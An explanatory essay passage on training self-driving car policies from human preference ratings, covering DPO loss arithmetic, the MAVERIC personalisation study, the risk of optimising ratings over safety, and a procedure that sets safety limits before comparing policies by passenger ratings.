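Suppose the original policy chose the preferred path 20 per cent of the time and the rejected one 40 per cent. Before training, both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If training brings both probabilities to 30 per cent, the bracket becomes ln(1.5) − ln(0.75), or 0.69, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.41. The formula contains no measure of safety, so if people prefer a dangerous path, training makes the policy more likely to choose it.

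The "preferences" often come from sources other than people's opinions. According to Yang and colleagues, VL-DPO has a vision-language model choose between paths, while TakeAD uses moments when an expert took over from the automation. DriveDPO combines similarity to human driving with safety rules to keep the policy from learning paths that look human but are unsafe. These methods may produce better driving, but only experiments with people can show whether passengers like the result.

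Developers can also train a separate model to predict human judgements, then use its predictions as a reward. Yang and colleagues include methods that use physiological signals, including brain activity, though these signals can change for reasons other than danger. Developers could similarly train the policy to keep perceived risk low, as predicted by a model such as PCAD.

Training a policy on a score can raise that score. On Waymo's leaderboard, Poutine, which used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, which was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, reached 7.56. The two also had different training data, so the reward may explain only part of the gap. More importantly, Poutine was trained on the same score that ranked it, so researchers would have to ask people whether they would rather ride with it.

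A less drastic option is to leave the policy unchanged and use predicted preferences to choose among several paths it proposes. Yang and colleagues point out that this can't help if all the proposals are poor. This limit is also a safeguard, because the policy can't learn new ways to please raters through selection alone.

### A car that adapts to its passenger

A single driving policy trained on everyone's preferences drives the same way for every passenger. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) developed an early alternative, *MAVERIC*, which learns one person's driving style and can then make it more cautious or more aggressive. They trained it on the driving of 30 people in a moving simulator, on a motorway-like road with light traffic.

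MAVERIC describes each person's driving style with three numbers. A neural network uses these numbers and the surrounding traffic to predict how fast the person would drive, how much distance they would keep and when they would change lanes. It also learns which changes to the numbers go with higher scores on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. The researchers shift a person's numbers in that direction to make the car drive more aggressively.

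Another 24 people drove the simulator themselves, then rode with an imitation of their own style and with bolder and more cautious versions. The imitation matched their speed with 94 per cent accuracy and the time they left before changing lanes with 80 per cent. More than a fifth preferred the bolder version and more than a quarter the more cautious one, so copying each person's own style would not have given many of them the ride they liked best.

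Conscientious participants tended to rate the cautious version better, and self-described fast drivers tended to rate the bolder one better than the imitation. The fast drivers' ratings seem to conflict with the Leeds simulator experiment in which even people who strongly sought excitement were more comfortable with calm driving. Both groups were small, and Schrum and colleagues call their personality analysis exploratory. A developer would do better to let passengers adjust how the car drives than to guess their preferences from a personality test.

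MAVERIC's design is also useful for safety. The neural network sends a target speed, following distance and lane changes to conventional controllers, which steer and brake and can keep the car from following too closely. But a minimum distance alone isn't enough. As the driving style became more aggressive, the average speed rose from 54.5 to 78.6 miles per hour, on a road with a limit of 55.

*Drive My Way*, one of the newer methods in the survey by Yang and colleagues, adapts a policy to a person's driving habits and to requests in ordinary language. Someone who asks for a quicker trip may be happy with earlier lane changes, which the car can make without speeding.

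### Should a car optimise what people like?

The case for using ratings is that nobody has written a formula for good driving. People can see that crossing a lane marking is sensible near roadworks and careless elsewhere. Their ratings also help show whether they will use the car. Scores calculated without ratings aren't neutral, as Bench2Drive's comfort score showed, because engineers have to choose the limits and weights and can choose badly.

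The argument against training policies on ratings is that training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that raters misjudge. Passengers' ratings would reward a policy for driving more smoothly but not for fixing a rare fault that those passengers never encounter, so the policy could become more dangerous while its ratings kept rising.

Chance errors also inflate the highest rating. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good versions of a policy, and each version's average rating differs from its true value by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest rating will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.25 points, too high. New raters can correct this error because their chance errors will be different, but they can't correct a mistake that all passengers make, such as trusting a car because it brakes gently.

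Averaging preferences can also produce driving that suits nobody. If a car is behind a slow lorry and half its passengers want it to overtake while half want it to wait, a policy that learned the average preference might hesitate and pull out late, which both groups would dislike. Following the majority avoids the hesitation, but if 60 per cent want to overtake, the other 40 per cent get a ride they don't want every time. Personalisation can solve this for the passengers, but the driver behind still has no say in a choice that affects them.

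I would worry more about training policies on ratings than about using ratings to compare finished ones, because training can produce a policy that learns to get high ratings without driving well. Comparing finished policies by their ratings can also lead to choosing the wrong one.

### Safety limits first

A more defensible procedure is to set safety limits first and use ratings only to choose among the policies that meet them. *NuPlan* had already mentioned a hierarchy of measures as an alternative to a weighted sum in 2021. *nuPlan-R* (2025) takes a step in this direction by measuring the share of situations in which a policy scores above 0.5 on every core measure, including safety, comfort and efficiency, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another.

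Suppose a developer tests three policies in 10,000 simulated emergencies and has passengers rate the policies on ordinary rides. Before seeing any results, the developer decides to reject any policy that causes more than five avoidable crashes.

| Policy | Avoidable crashes | Average rating out of 10 | Rating minus 0.05 per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| B | 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| C | 1 | 6.1 | 6.05 |

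A has the better weighted score in the last column because its pleasant ride outweighs its ten extra crashes. The limit rules out A, so B is chosen. The developer could have reached the same result by giving crashes more weight, but would have had to know how much was enough.

Safety limits should cover rare events as well as everyday measures such as headway and required deceleration, and they should protect nearby drivers as well as passengers. Comfort limits shouldn't override them, since a car sometimes has to brake hard. Tests also need many runs, because a policy with no crashes in 10,000 independent runs could still have a true crash rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Simulated emergencies also may not match real ones.

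Passengers can then compare the remaining policies in a moving vehicle, in varied order and without knowing which is which. Drivers of nearby cars should rate them too. If the developer uses these ratings to refine a policy, the refined version has to pass the safety tests again, and people whose ratings weren't used to train it should judge it.

One good objection to rigid limits is that they can forbid sensible driving, as the lane-keeping rule does, so developers should reserve them for real dangers and leave matters of context to human judgement. Another is that every policy that passes counts as equally safe. In the example, B had two crashes and C had one. That difference could easily be chance, but if further tests confirmed it, a better rating would be a poor reason to choose B.
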